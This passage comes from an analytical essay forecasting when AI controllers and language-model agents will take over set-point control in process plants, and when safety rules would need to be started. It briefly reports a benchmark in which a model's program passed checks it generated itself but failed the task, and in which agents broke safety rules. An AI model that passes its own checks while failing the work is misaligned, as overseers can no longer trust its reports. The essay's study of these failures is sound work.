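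METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double holds up well under checking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so the error hardly matters to a forecast measured in years. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the early rise was therefore easy, but the progress since March 2025 has been at horizons longer than 30 minutes.

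A bigger problem is that people read a benchmark of software engineering as a forecast for knowledge work in general, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train a model on millions of such tasks because each attempt can be scored immediately. Models do worse where success is harder to judge. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

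A simulator can score a process controller's moves automatically, so training could improve AI quickly at any control task that a good simulator covers. But a simulator can't score a response to a fault that its builders didn't anticipate.

Even in software, benchmarks can greatly overstate how well AI performs in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's models succeeded 80 percent of the time on internal tasks that were about 12 minutes long. The benchmark-based estimate of that task length for the same models was 33 times as long, and for Google's models it was 41 times the internal figure. Critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are.

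If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings at 3.6 months each, real work would trail the benchmarks by only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore the fast case for forecasts of work in a plant.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the pace to increase further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that in 2027, AI will probably become so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used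 to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Rapid progress in AI affects only the date when the AI is ready. If unfinished preparation is holding a plant back, that progress changes the plant's start date only if agents also speed up the preparation.

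### The record of AI forecasts

Most forecasters have recently expected too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The errors were much larger for some kinds of question than for others:

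| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
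| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment so far | No large effect (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low by a factor of three, and the usual forecast for work tasks was too low by a factor of 1.4. Most forecasters were right about GDP and employment. This record is a good reason to forecast an earlier date for AI being able to run a unit, but a much weaker reason to raise the forecast growth rate of adoption, where past errors were smaller.

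The accuracy of past forecasts also depends on who made them. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

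Judging a forecast too early can also mislead. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the newer tasks are harder.

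### Agents that do the engineers' work

If agents could do most of the plant testing and modelling that a new controller needs, suppliers could equip more plants each year and charge less for each one. This saving in work would be more likely than any other proposed cause of fast growth to make agents spread faster than MPC.

The most impressive results so far are in writing control logic. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the automation supplier ABB is adding to its engineering software. Engineers usually work from a control narrative, a prose document that might specify that acid may flow into a reactor only while the level is between 20 and 90 percent. Turning one section of the narrative into a diagram of connected function blocks takes them one to two hours, and a mid-sized plant may need ten engineers for more than a year.

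The tool splits the narrative into sections and uses a language model to choose a control strategy, pick blocks from a library, connect them, and add interlocks and alarms. Ordinary software then draws the diagram. On 65 test cases, 98.6 percent of the connections were correct, and Koziolek and colleagues estimate that the tool could save 94 to 96 percent of the labour.

These are ABB's results for its own product. The paper's main example, a fertilizer reactor, has 32 connections. If each has a 98.6 percent chance of being correct and errors occur at random, the chance that all 32 are correct is 0.986^32, or about 64 percent. About one diagram of this size in three would contain a mistake, and an engineer would have to check every diagram to find the mistakes. Extensive testing also follows the drawing stage, and a tool that only speeds up drawing doesn't shorten it.

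*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs written by language models would work on a machine. The programs ran in a simulation of moving equipment, with 100 tasks and 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. In one example, a gripper has to hold a workpiece before a lift raises it. A program that closes the gripper, waits a fixed time and starts the lift works unless the gripper is slow. In that case the lift rises without the workpiece, even though every command came in the right order.

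| Difficulty | What the program has to coordinate | Success rate of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Steps within one function | 84.0% |
| Medium | Several functions in one job | 84.1% |
| Hard | Independent jobs that share equipment | 24.5% |

On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5's programs also broke a safety rule in 65 percent of the motion-control runs and 32 percent of the runs that handled workpieces. Automatic verification did not consistently improve the results. One program passed every check its own verification system generated but could not finish the task, because the program and the checks were based on the same misinterpretation of a sensor. Whoever checks an agent's logic should therefore work from the plant's requirements, independently of the agent.

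The hard-task score probably understates what agents could do by late 2026. Each model wrote three separate programs per task without tools and could not see them run or revise them. GPT-5.5 is also older than the GPT-6 models. An agent with access to the simulator could see the lift leave the workpiece behind and correct the program. However, the tasks covered factory equipment rather than continuous processes, so the score is weak evidence of whether an agent could write the start-up logic for a distillation column.

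Agents can also build process models. The system in *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) uses four language-model agents in turn to write a script that creates a working model in Aspen HYSYS, a standard simulator. In *Context is all you need* (2026), one agent designs a process, such as a sequence of separation steps, and a second writes and runs the simulation. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) reports that an agent could build a model from a single request, but that an expert still had to supervise because the agent oversimplified and made calculation errors. The simulators cause part of the difficulty. According to *CRAFTS* (2026), commercial products typically don't give software a uniform way to inspect the whole model, which makes faults harder to locate.

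An AI controller needs a model of the plant in its actual condition, including any sticking valves and fouled heat exchangers, whereas a design model describes how the plant should work. Agents could plan the plant test, fit the model and write the report, but technicians still have to repair faulty equipment such as a sticking valve.

Cheaper engineering could still change the forecast substantially. In the earlier example, the owner of a small unit waits about 11 years for the cost of AI control to fall from $400,000 to $60,000, with costs halving every four years. Suppose engineering accounts for $300,000 of the original cost and agents eliminate 90 percent of it. The cost immediately drops to $130,000, and the owner waits only about four and a half years. The saturation level could also rise, because AI control would pay for itself on some units at $130,000 but never at $400,000.

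### Reliability on easy tasks and in rare situations

A model can solve a famous mathematical problem and still miscount the mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions were grouped into sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered correctly 97.8 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. On this stricter score, GPT-6.2 Astra got 92.4 percent, and the top five models averaged 85.8 percent. Small error rates add up when a system has to be right every time, as it would if it chose new targets for a column 144 times a shift.

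Engineers can find a repeatable error in testing and block it with a fixed rule, but an error that appears in one run out of six may not show up until the system is controlling the plant. GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same questions each time, so its score for getting a question right four times out of four was 97.5 percent, hardly lower than its score for a single try. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions a model always failed, and the rest came from questions it failed only sometimes.

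People were less accurate than the best models. When Kelly and colleagues gave four people one question from each family, 90.8 percent of the answers were right, even after the researchers removed the questions that more than one person got wrong. The researchers had also chosen questions that earlier models failed, which made the test harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. Plants already deal with operators' mistakes, but AI adds the risk that hundreds of plants could run the same model and make the same mistake in the same situation.

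About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. That would matter for an agent that reads piping diagrams or watches a gauge through a camera, but much less for one that receives numbers from a DCS. These results are therefore a minor reason to delay letting agents choose routine set points. Faults and start-ups are rare, so a month of normal running can't show a plant how an agent would handle a failed condenser. Concern about reliability should delay the use of agents for those decisions more than for set points.

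### Small gains and large accidents

Where MPC already works well, AI may have little left to improve. The large unit in the earlier example spends $30 million a year on energy. If good MPC leaves only 0.2 percent of that for AI to save, the gain is $60,000 a year, and a $400,000 controller takes almost seven years to pay for itself. An owner who requires payback within three years will never buy it at that price, which lowers the saturation level. If agents cut the cost to $130,000, the payback falls to just over two years and the owner buys. The forecast therefore has to consider the gain and the engineering cost together.

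Accidents can outweigh any of these savings. The Texas City explosion cost more than $1.5 billion. If AI control saved a unit $300,000 a year but raised the yearly chance of such an accident by one in 5,000, the expected loss would cancel the saving, even before counting deaths. If it instead lowered the chance by one in 5,000, perhaps by detecting that more liquid was entering a tower than leaving it, it would be worth twice as much as its energy savings alone.

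Nobody will be able to measure such a small difference in accident rates for a long time. Even with no accidents, it takes about 15,000 unit-years of operation to show with 95 percent confidence that the accident rate is below one in 5,000 unit-years. With 500 units running, that is 30 years. Managers will have to decide on other grounds, such as how tightly fixed limits confine the AI and whether the separate safety system would catch its worst mistake. These grounds favour adopting AI earlier for adjusting a set point within a narrow range than for running a start-up. A serious accident would also slow adoption everywhere for some years, including at plants where the AI was working well.

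### From capability to adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between what AI can do, the products people build with it, and the changes organizations make to use those products. They expect the organizational changes to take decades, and adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as they are in refineries and chemical plants. The history of model predictive control (MPC) supports their prediction.

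OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue shows that businesses are buying AI very quickly, which answers the claim that organizations are slow to buy it. But buying AI is different from giving it authority over a process. A refinery could pay for an AI assistant for every engineer without letting any of the assistants change a set point.

A better reply is that very capable AI could do much of the organizational work itself, such as drafting procedures, preparing the safety review and training operators on a simulator. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, this could happen soon, and the preparation that took ENEOS Materials 17 months might take only a few. A plant would still have to wait for its next shutdown, and cautious managers would want to see years of safe operation elsewhere. So even on this view, very capable AI would bring the start date forward more at low-hazard plants with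 modern controls than at an old refinery.

Evidence from plants doesn't yet settle the dispute. While the time horizon rose from one hour to as many as 27, the only publicly known AI systems acting without approval in process plants were still a handful of trained controllers, none of them language-model agents. This seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor, but a project that began with the models of early 2026 and took as long as the one at ENEOS Materials would not reach closed-loop control until the second half of 2027. If no agents are choosing set points by the end of 2028, when such projects will have had time to finish, the case for rapid adoption will be much weaker.

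### What a test of plant control would measure

Software benchmarks leave out most of what makes a control room difficult. A programmer can run the code, see it fail and try again, but conditions in a distillation column keep changing while the agent computes its next action. The column's instruments may also be wrong, and an overflow can't be undone.

A useful test would use a simulated plant that keeps running while the agent decides, unlike Vyas and Mercangöz's. It would include false sensor readings, jammed valves and faults new to the agent's developers. It would score production and safety separately, as *PLCWorld* does, because an agent can meet its production target while breaking a safety rule. It would repeat each fault several times with small changes, as Kelly and colleagues do with their questions. Experienced operators with well-tuned MPC would face the same faults, since an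 agent only has to do better than the people and software it would replace.

The number of runs matters as much as the design. If an agent handles 20 different faults without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 consecutive runs without a failure. Simulated runs take little effort, so a supplier has little reason to report only 20.

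Results like these would inform a forecast. If an agent passed tests on routine set points but failed on start-ups, the forecast would need a separate start date for each. If it handled everything safely but saved no more than MPC, the forecast would keep the same start date but lower the saturation level.

The agent would then need an advisory trial at a real plant, as at ENEOS Materials, partly to check that the simulator behaves like the plant. A six-month trial might include only one or two serious faults, so it can't replace tests with simulated faults.

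## Calculating a forecast

A forecaster can use simple arithmetic to calculate AI's share of control in any year from each kind of plant's start date, growth rate, upgrade period and ceiling. The forecast below does this for process plants worldwide. It is only an illustration, since most of its inputs are assumptions, and readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate.

The forecast covers the set points and valves that operators adjusted by hand in 2026, and estimates the share of their running hours during which an AI system controls them. This share includes control by both trained controllers and language-model agents. Faults and start-ups would need a separate forecast, with later start dates.

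### The inputs

Each cell gives the slow, middle and fast values in that order. Each date means the end of that year. The dates and depths apply to AI that acts under supervision.

| Input | Large continuous plants with MPC | Medium plants with modern controllers | Small plants with old controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all set-point hours | 50% in every case | 30% in every case | 20% in every case |
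| Plants that are ready | 40 / 60 / 90% | 30 / 50 / 80% | 10 / 20 / 60% |
| Start date | 2029 / 2027 / 2027 | 2032 / 2029 / 2028 | 2037 / 2032 / 2029 |
| Yearly rise in new-installation share, in points | 2 / 7 / 20 | 2 / 7 / 20 | 2 / 7 / 20 |
| Years between upgrades | 8 / 5 / 3 | 10 / 8 / 5 | 25 / 20 / 10 |
| Depth of use | 20 / 40 / 60% | 25 / 50 / 75% | 25 / 50 / 75% |

A plant is ready if it has the working valves, data connections and staff that AI control needs. Some ready plants upgrade their controls each year, and the new-installation share is the percentage of those plants that include AI control in the upgrade. The share starts at zero and rises by the same number of percentage points each year until it reaches 100 percent.

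Two of the three growth rates are based on machine tools. The slow case is close to the rate for NC machines, whose share of Japan's metal-cutting machine production rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year from 1970 to 1986. The middle case uses the rate for CNC lathes, whose share of Japan's lathe exports rose by 7 points a year from 1975 to 1985. The fast case has no precedent among the technologies compared earlier. It assumes that agents do most of the engineering and that within five years every ready plant chooses AI when it upgrades.

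Adoption in the middle case also slows roughly as MPC adoption did. Among large plants, it takes two and a half years to double from the 2032 level and another five to double again.

The ready shares are guesses, but there are reasons to keep them low for small plants. Sundeep Ravande, who runs a plant operations software company, says in Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* that many of his customers still use paper, binders and walkie-talkies. Gas Processing News' *Schneider Electric global study shows energy industry ramping up investment* (2026) reports that 30 percent of the energy and chemical executives surveyed named legacy systems as a barrier to autonomy.

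Even the fast case starts no earlier than the end of 2027, because a project that began with the models of early 2026 would need until then to close the loop. The forecast leaves out the few plants that already run trained controllers, so its 2028 figures are slightly too low. Depth is lower at large plants because MPC already automates many of the easiest set points.

The other two authority levels use the same table with different start dates and depths. For AI that acts after approval, the start date is two years earlier in the slow case, one year earlier in the middle case and the same in the fast case, and depth is a quarter higher. For AI that acts without continuous supervision, the start date is ten, five and two years later in the same three cases, and depth is half as high. The long delay reflects what suppliers themselves expect. Yokogawa would have reason to promise more, but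 Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a consultant there, told Chemical Processing that plants will still need a person in the loop to make sure the AI isn't going wrong.

### One result, step by step

Take AI that acts under supervision in the middle case at the end of 2035, beginning with the large plants:

1. The new-installation share has been rising for eight years, so it has reached 8 × 7 = 56 percent.
2. Five years earlier, at the beginning of the current upgrade period, it was 3 × 7 = 21 percent. The average over the period is (21 + 56) / 2 = 38.5 percent, which is the share of ready plants that now have AI control.
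3. Since 60 percent of large plants are ready, 0.60 × 38.5 = 23.1 percent of them have it.
4. AI controls 40 percent of the set-point hours at those plants, or 0.40 × 23.1 = 9.24 percent of the group's hours.
5. Large plants have half of all set-point hours, so they add 4.62 points to the total.

Medium plants start two years later and upgrade every eight years, so their average covers two years at zero and six years in which the new-installation share rises from 0 to 42 percent. That average is 6 × 21 / 8 = 15.75 percent. Multiplying it by the ready share, the depth and the group's share of hours (0.50 × 0.50 × 0.30) gives 1.18 percentage points. Small plants have had only three years of a 20-year upgrade period and add 0.03 points. The total is 5.8 percent.

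The same calculation gives the rest of the table. Each figure is a percentage of set-point hours and includes hours at any higher authority level, so the hours in which AI acts under supervision also count in the rows for action after approval.

| Authority level | Case | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts after approval | Slow | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| | Middle | 0.4 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 18 |
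| | Fast | 1.1 | 12 | 56 | 66 |
| Acts under supervision | Slow | 0 | under 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| | Middle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 13 |
| | Fast | 0.9 | 9.6 | 45 | 53 |
| Acts without continuous supervision | Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 0.1 |
| | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| | Fast | 0 | 0.5 | 17 | 25 |

AI adoption in the middle case would look much higher by the "any use" measure. In 2035, 23 percent of large plants would have some AI acting without prior approval, but AI would control only 9 percent of those plants' set-point hours.

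The fast figure for supervised AI in 2035 is more than 200 times the slow one. That gap exaggerates the uncertainty, because the slow case assumes that every input is unfavorable to adoption and the fast case assumes that none is.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their middle values, moves the 5.8 percent figure for 2035 as follows:

| Input changed | With the slow value | With the fast value |
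|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in new-installation share | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Depth of use | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| Plants that are ready | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Start date | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Years between upgrades | 4.3% | 7.4% |

Growth in the new-installation share affects the forecast far more than any other input. If the five inputs vary independently, combining their errors in the usual way (adding the squares of the changes on a logarithmic scale) gives a range of about 1 to 18 percent for 2035. The true range is probably somewhat wider because the inputs are not independent. Very capable agents would speed up installation, make more plants ready and handle more of the decisions at each plant, all at the same time.

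For 2030, the start date matters more on the downside. With the slow start dates, the middle figure drops from 0.8 percent to less than 0.1 percent, because large plants would have had only one year of growth. The inputs that set the ceiling have more effect by 2040 than in 2030. The middle case can never exceed 21.5 percent, and using the fast value for growth, depth or readiness alone raises the 2040 figure from 13 percent to between 19 and 20 percent.

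The depth assumption is especially doubtful. After more than four years, the AI at Yokkaichi still controls only two valves, which could mean a depth of about 5 percent. If depth were 5 percent everywhere, the middle figure for 2035 would be 0.7 percent instead of 5.8 percent. But ENEOS Materials had to prove the method before anyone could extend it, so later adopters should go further. A depth of 40 percent requires suppliers to make the tenth controller at a plant much cheaper than the first.

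### How published forecasts compare

Published forecasts of industrial autonomy mostly give far higher numbers. The boldest is in Yokogawa's *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy* (2020), for which the research company Omdia surveyed more than 500 decision-makers in the process industries in mid-2020. Sixty-four percent of them, and 74 percent of the refiners, expected to reach Yokogawa's Level 5, completely autonomous operations including the supply chain, by 2030. The closest row above, AI without continuous supervision, is at half a percent in 2030 even in the fast case.

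The date for part of that prediction has already passed. According to Yokogawa, 1 percent of respondents expected Level 5 in 2020 and 19 percent expected it by 2023. In March 2023, an AI controlling two valves on one column was still newsworthy. The respondents may not have meant plants without people by Level 5, because only 22 percent listed optimizing staffing levels among their top four objectives.

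The next year's survey, reported in Yokogawa's *The Acceleration of Industrial Autonomy and Its Impact on Sustainable Manufacturing*, suggests the same. In it, 51 percent of respondents said they were scaling up industrial autonomy across several sites or business functions. But when asked what the term meant for their business, 58 percent chose extensive automation that also assists people, and only 29 percent chose a self-governing system needing little or no human intervention. A forecast that treated the 51 percent as the share of plants that are self-governing would be badly wrong.

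Schneider Electric's 2026 survey shows the same pattern. Control Global reports that the 400 executives expected half of their sectors to be fully automated by 2030. They also hoped to raise their average level from 3.52 to 4.02 on ARC's scale. If half of the organizations reached Level 5 and the overall average were 4.02, the other half would average about 3.04, which is below the 3.52 average that respondents claim today. More likely, respondents used "fully" loosely. North American respondents aimed for the fastest rise, from 3.31 to 4.16, according to Chemical Engineering.

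Schneider Electric and Yokogawa sell the systems that their surveys find customers want. Schneider Electric commissioned its study with two research firms, according to its *New Study Shows Energy Industry Accelerating Shift Toward Autonomous Operations by 2030*. Devan Pillay, who heads its heavy-industry business, says in Soyka (2026), *Global Autonomous Adoption*, that companies could achieve full autonomy by 2030 with existing technology. This doesn't make the survey answers false, but both companies gain when managers read that competitors are ahead, and neither loses anything if plants aren't autonomous by 2030.

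The consultancy Gartner's forecast is easier to compare because it specifies an authority level. *Gartner Manufacturing Predicts*, the software vendor Bassetti Group's summary of a December 2025 report, says AI agents will orchestrate 10 percent of key production, quality and maintenance use cases by 2030, up from 2 percent, with people keeping final approval. That is a doubling roughly every two years, which matches MPC's long-run average. Gartner's 10 percent lies between the middle case (1.8 percent) and the fast case (12 percent) for AI that acts after approval. However, Gartner counts use cases, including maintenance, and scheduling a repair is much easier to hand over than a reflux set point.

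Gartner also expects 15 percent of process plants to have closed-loop digital twins by 2030, according to Bassetti Group's *The Manufacturing Double Helix*. These are live models of a plant that calculate better operating points and send control recommendations back to the process. In the fast case, about 5 percent of all plants have AI control in 2030, a third of Gartner's figure, assuming that 10 percent of plants are large, 30 percent medium and 60 percent small. The definitions could account for the whole difference, because Gartner's figure may include twins that only make recommendations, without authority over the process, and twins that run a conventional optimizer instead of AI.

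Gartner's own survey data support a lower forecast. Gartner (2025) surveyed 128 leaders responsible for manufacturing or supply chains and found that two-thirds of organizations were not pursuing the redesign of operations that advanced automation needs. If only a third of plants in each group were ready, the middle figure for 2035 would fall from 5.8 to 3.4 percent.

Two other forecasts bear only indirectly on AI control. IDC's *Charting the AI-driven future of manufacturing* (2025) predicts that 30 percent of factories will manage their control systems centrally on open, software-based platforms by 2029. That would make more plants ready for AI control, but IDC, a market research company, also describes the adoption of agents in manufacturing as slow. PwC's *Global Industrial Manufacturing Sector Outlook* (2026), based on responses from 443 executives, finds that the share of manufacturers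 with highly automated key processes should rise from 18 to 50 percent by 2030. A robot welding line would count as highly automated, so the forecast is a poor guide to refineries. It does support separate curves for different firms, since Weber (2026) reports in *Manufacturers Plan to Double Down on Automation* that the most advanced fifth of companies expect to go from 29 to 65 percent, and the rest from 15 to 45.

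### China's targets

China's government has set targets higher than any of these forecasts. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) calls for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are goals rather than predictions, and they cover consumption and public services as well as industry. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the government has given no guidance on how to measure penetration.

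China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets a target of 1,000 high-level industrial agents by 2027 and calls for deeper use of AI in core process control. It also calls for AI in design, sales forecasting and customer service, so most of the agents may never control an industrial process. But if 100 of them acted without prior approval, each in a different process plant, the publicly known total would rise from two plants to about 100.

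China could therefore run ahead of the middle case, and a forecaster with good Chinese data should give it a separate row. The available figures are not yet specific enough for that. The ministry says more than 30 percent of manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to CGTN (2026), but that figure covers AI used for any purpose. The ministry also tracks control equipment, and Huanqiu reports that major industrial enterprises had 68.6 percent of their key processes under numerical control at the end of 2025. If the ministry added a question about AI to that count and specified the authority level, the results would be better evidence than any forecast described here.

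### What should change the forecast by the end of 2028

The forecast will be easier to correct than to get right the first time. Each observation in the table changes one input of the middle case, which puts 5.8 percent of set-point hours under supervised AI in 2035. The last column gives the new share after that change. The sizes of the input changes are judgments.

| Observation | Change to the inputs | New figure for 2035 |
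|---|---|---|
| At least 20 process plants are publicly known to run AI routinely without prior approval | Yearly rise of 12 points instead of 7 | 10.0% |
| Five or fewer are known | Yearly rise of 5 points | 4.2% |
| The Borouge or ADNOC trial system is in routine use by the end of 2027 | All start dates one year earlier | 7.1% |
| Neither is in routine use by the end of 2028 | All start dates one year later | 4.6% |
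| Language-model agents choose set points without approval for 90 days at three companies' plants | Depth rises to the fast values | 8.7% |
| No commercial plant lets an agent do so | Depth falls by a quarter | 4.4% |
| Several ordinary customers go from order to closed loop in under six months | Ready shares rise to 75, 65 and 40% | 7.4% |
| A survey of users finds AI controllers switched off a fifth of the time | Depth falls by a fifth | 4.7% |
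| AI control causes a serious accident | All start dates two years later | 3.5% |

The threshold of 20 plants comes from the model. If the world has 1,000 large continuous plants, the middle case adds about four adopters by the end of 2028 and the fast case about 30. A count of 20 would be closer to the fast case, but a single supplier with one eager customer could account for many of those plants, so the count should move the yearly rise only part of the way to 20 points. A low count should change the estimate even less, because companies don't announce every controller they install.

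Borouge is a useful case to watch because its dates are public. Indian Chemical News' *Borouge, Honeywell collaborate for AI-powered autonomous operations* (2025) reports that it announced the project with Honeywell in June 2025. Only about six months later, on January 7, 2026, it announced the completed proof of concept, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). If Borouge is still assessing whether to extend the system at the end of 2028, three and a half years after the first announcement, the obstacle is probably the plant or the business case, not the software. The ADNOC trial ran for seven months on a refinery unit that treats oil products with hydrogen, and Soyka describes it as validating a "semi-autonomous to fully autonomous" model. Routine use there would count only if AI changes set points without prior approval.

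Product launches should not change the forecast. The Emerson agents that Cassels described would matter only if they helped customers complete control projects faster, which the six-month test would detect.

Several of these observations could occur together, and some overlap. For example, three companies running agents without approval would also add to the count of 20 plants. A forecaster should change each input once, using the strongest evidence for it, and recalculate the whole table, because multiplying the separate effects would count the same plants twice.

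## Setting the date by which oversight must be ready

An adoption forecast also tells the people who write safety rules when they need to start. They choose the level of AI authority at which existing checks stop working and read its date from the forecast. From that date they subtract the oversight lead time, which is how long it takes to write, adopt and staff new rules and checks:

latest start = date that level arrives − oversight lead time

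### Counting back from the trigger

Today's checks mostly rely on a person reviewing a decision before it is carried out. That still happens when an AI advises or acts after approval. The checks begin to fail when an AI acts under supervision, because its mistakes reach the process before anyone has looked at them. CISA warns that such problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them".

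A single plant with such a system doesn't need a new standard, since the supplier's specialists are probably watching it closely. By the time 50 plants have such systems, customers are buying AI control as an ordinary product. If the world has 1,000 large continuous plants, those 50 would be 5 percent of them, and that share can serve as the trigger.

In the middle case of the forecast, large plants start adopting at the end of 2027. After t years (up to five), the percentage of them with AI that acts under supervision is:

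0.60 × (7t × t/2) / 5 = 0.42 × t²

This estimate assumes that 60 percent of plants are ready, that plants upgrade every five years, and that the agents' share of new installations rises from zero by 7 percentage points a year. Their share of all plants then reaches 5 percent after about three and a half years, in mid-2031. If a standard takes five years, work on it has to begin in 2026, and it is already December.

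The same calculation gives the other cases. Operation without continuous supervision has its own columns in the table because it needs different rules, for example on who is responsible for the equipment when nobody is at the screens.

| Case | 5% of large plants have AI acting under supervision | Work must begin | 5% have AI acting without continuous supervision | Work must begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
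| Slow | 2040 | 2035 | 2050 | 2045 |
| Middle | 2031 | 2026 | 2036 | 2031 |
| Fast | 2029 | 2024 | 2031 | 2026 |

In the fast case, the work should have begun two years ago. How much the late start matters depends on how quickly adoption grows after the trigger. Suppose work on a standard begins in January 2027 and takes five years. By the time the standard was ready, AI would be acting without prior approval in about 7 percent of large plants in the middle case and 45 percent in the fast case.

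Even if only the growth rate takes its fast value, the trigger comes at the start of 2030, and the share is 19 percent when the standard is ready. Rule-makers might reasonably decline to plan for the full fast case, which assumes that every input favours adoption.

The 5 percent trigger is a judgment. In the middle case, adoption would reach 1 percent in 2029 and 20 percent in 2035. Rule-makers should set the trigger before adoption gets close to it, because companies that have already installed AI will have an interest in a higher one.

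### How long earlier safety rules took

Five years is reasonable for an international standard but optimistic for a US regulation. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard between 1981 and 2010. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years. A document from the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees US labor law, gives the average as seven years and nine months. At that pace, work on a rule for mid-2031 should have begun in 2023.

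Legal deadlines seem to speed up OSHA rulemaking. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, a law firm's account of testimony on the GAO findings, reports that 9 of the 58 standards had deadlines set by law and that OSHA finished those in half the time on average. But Congress may set deadlines mainly for rules that already have wide support, so a deadline alone might not save four years.

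The delay can lead to deaths. The Senate document describes how the Chemical Safety Board recommended a rule to prevent explosions of combustible dust. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more at another plant. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA still had no rule.

The closest precedent for AI control is the US rule on managing hazardous processes. A gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, and OSHA then found that its standards did not specifically cover large chemical releases. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) recounts that the agency proposed a rule in July 1990, held two sets of hearings that produced almost 4,000 pages of testimony, and reopened the record to take comments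 on a study of contract workers. The rule took effect in May 1992.

That looks quick because it leaves out the years of inspections and studies OSHA did before the proposal. Plants then had until May 1997, more than 12 years after Bhopal, to finish their first hazard analyses.

International standards for computers in safety systems also arrived well after the computers. Plants increasingly used computers for safety functions during the 1980s. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), written in the 1990s, cites a 1993 draft of the general standard that became IEC 61508. The standard was still a draft when Brazendale (1995) explained it to chemical engineers in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1998) published the first part in December 1998.

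| Rule or standard | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
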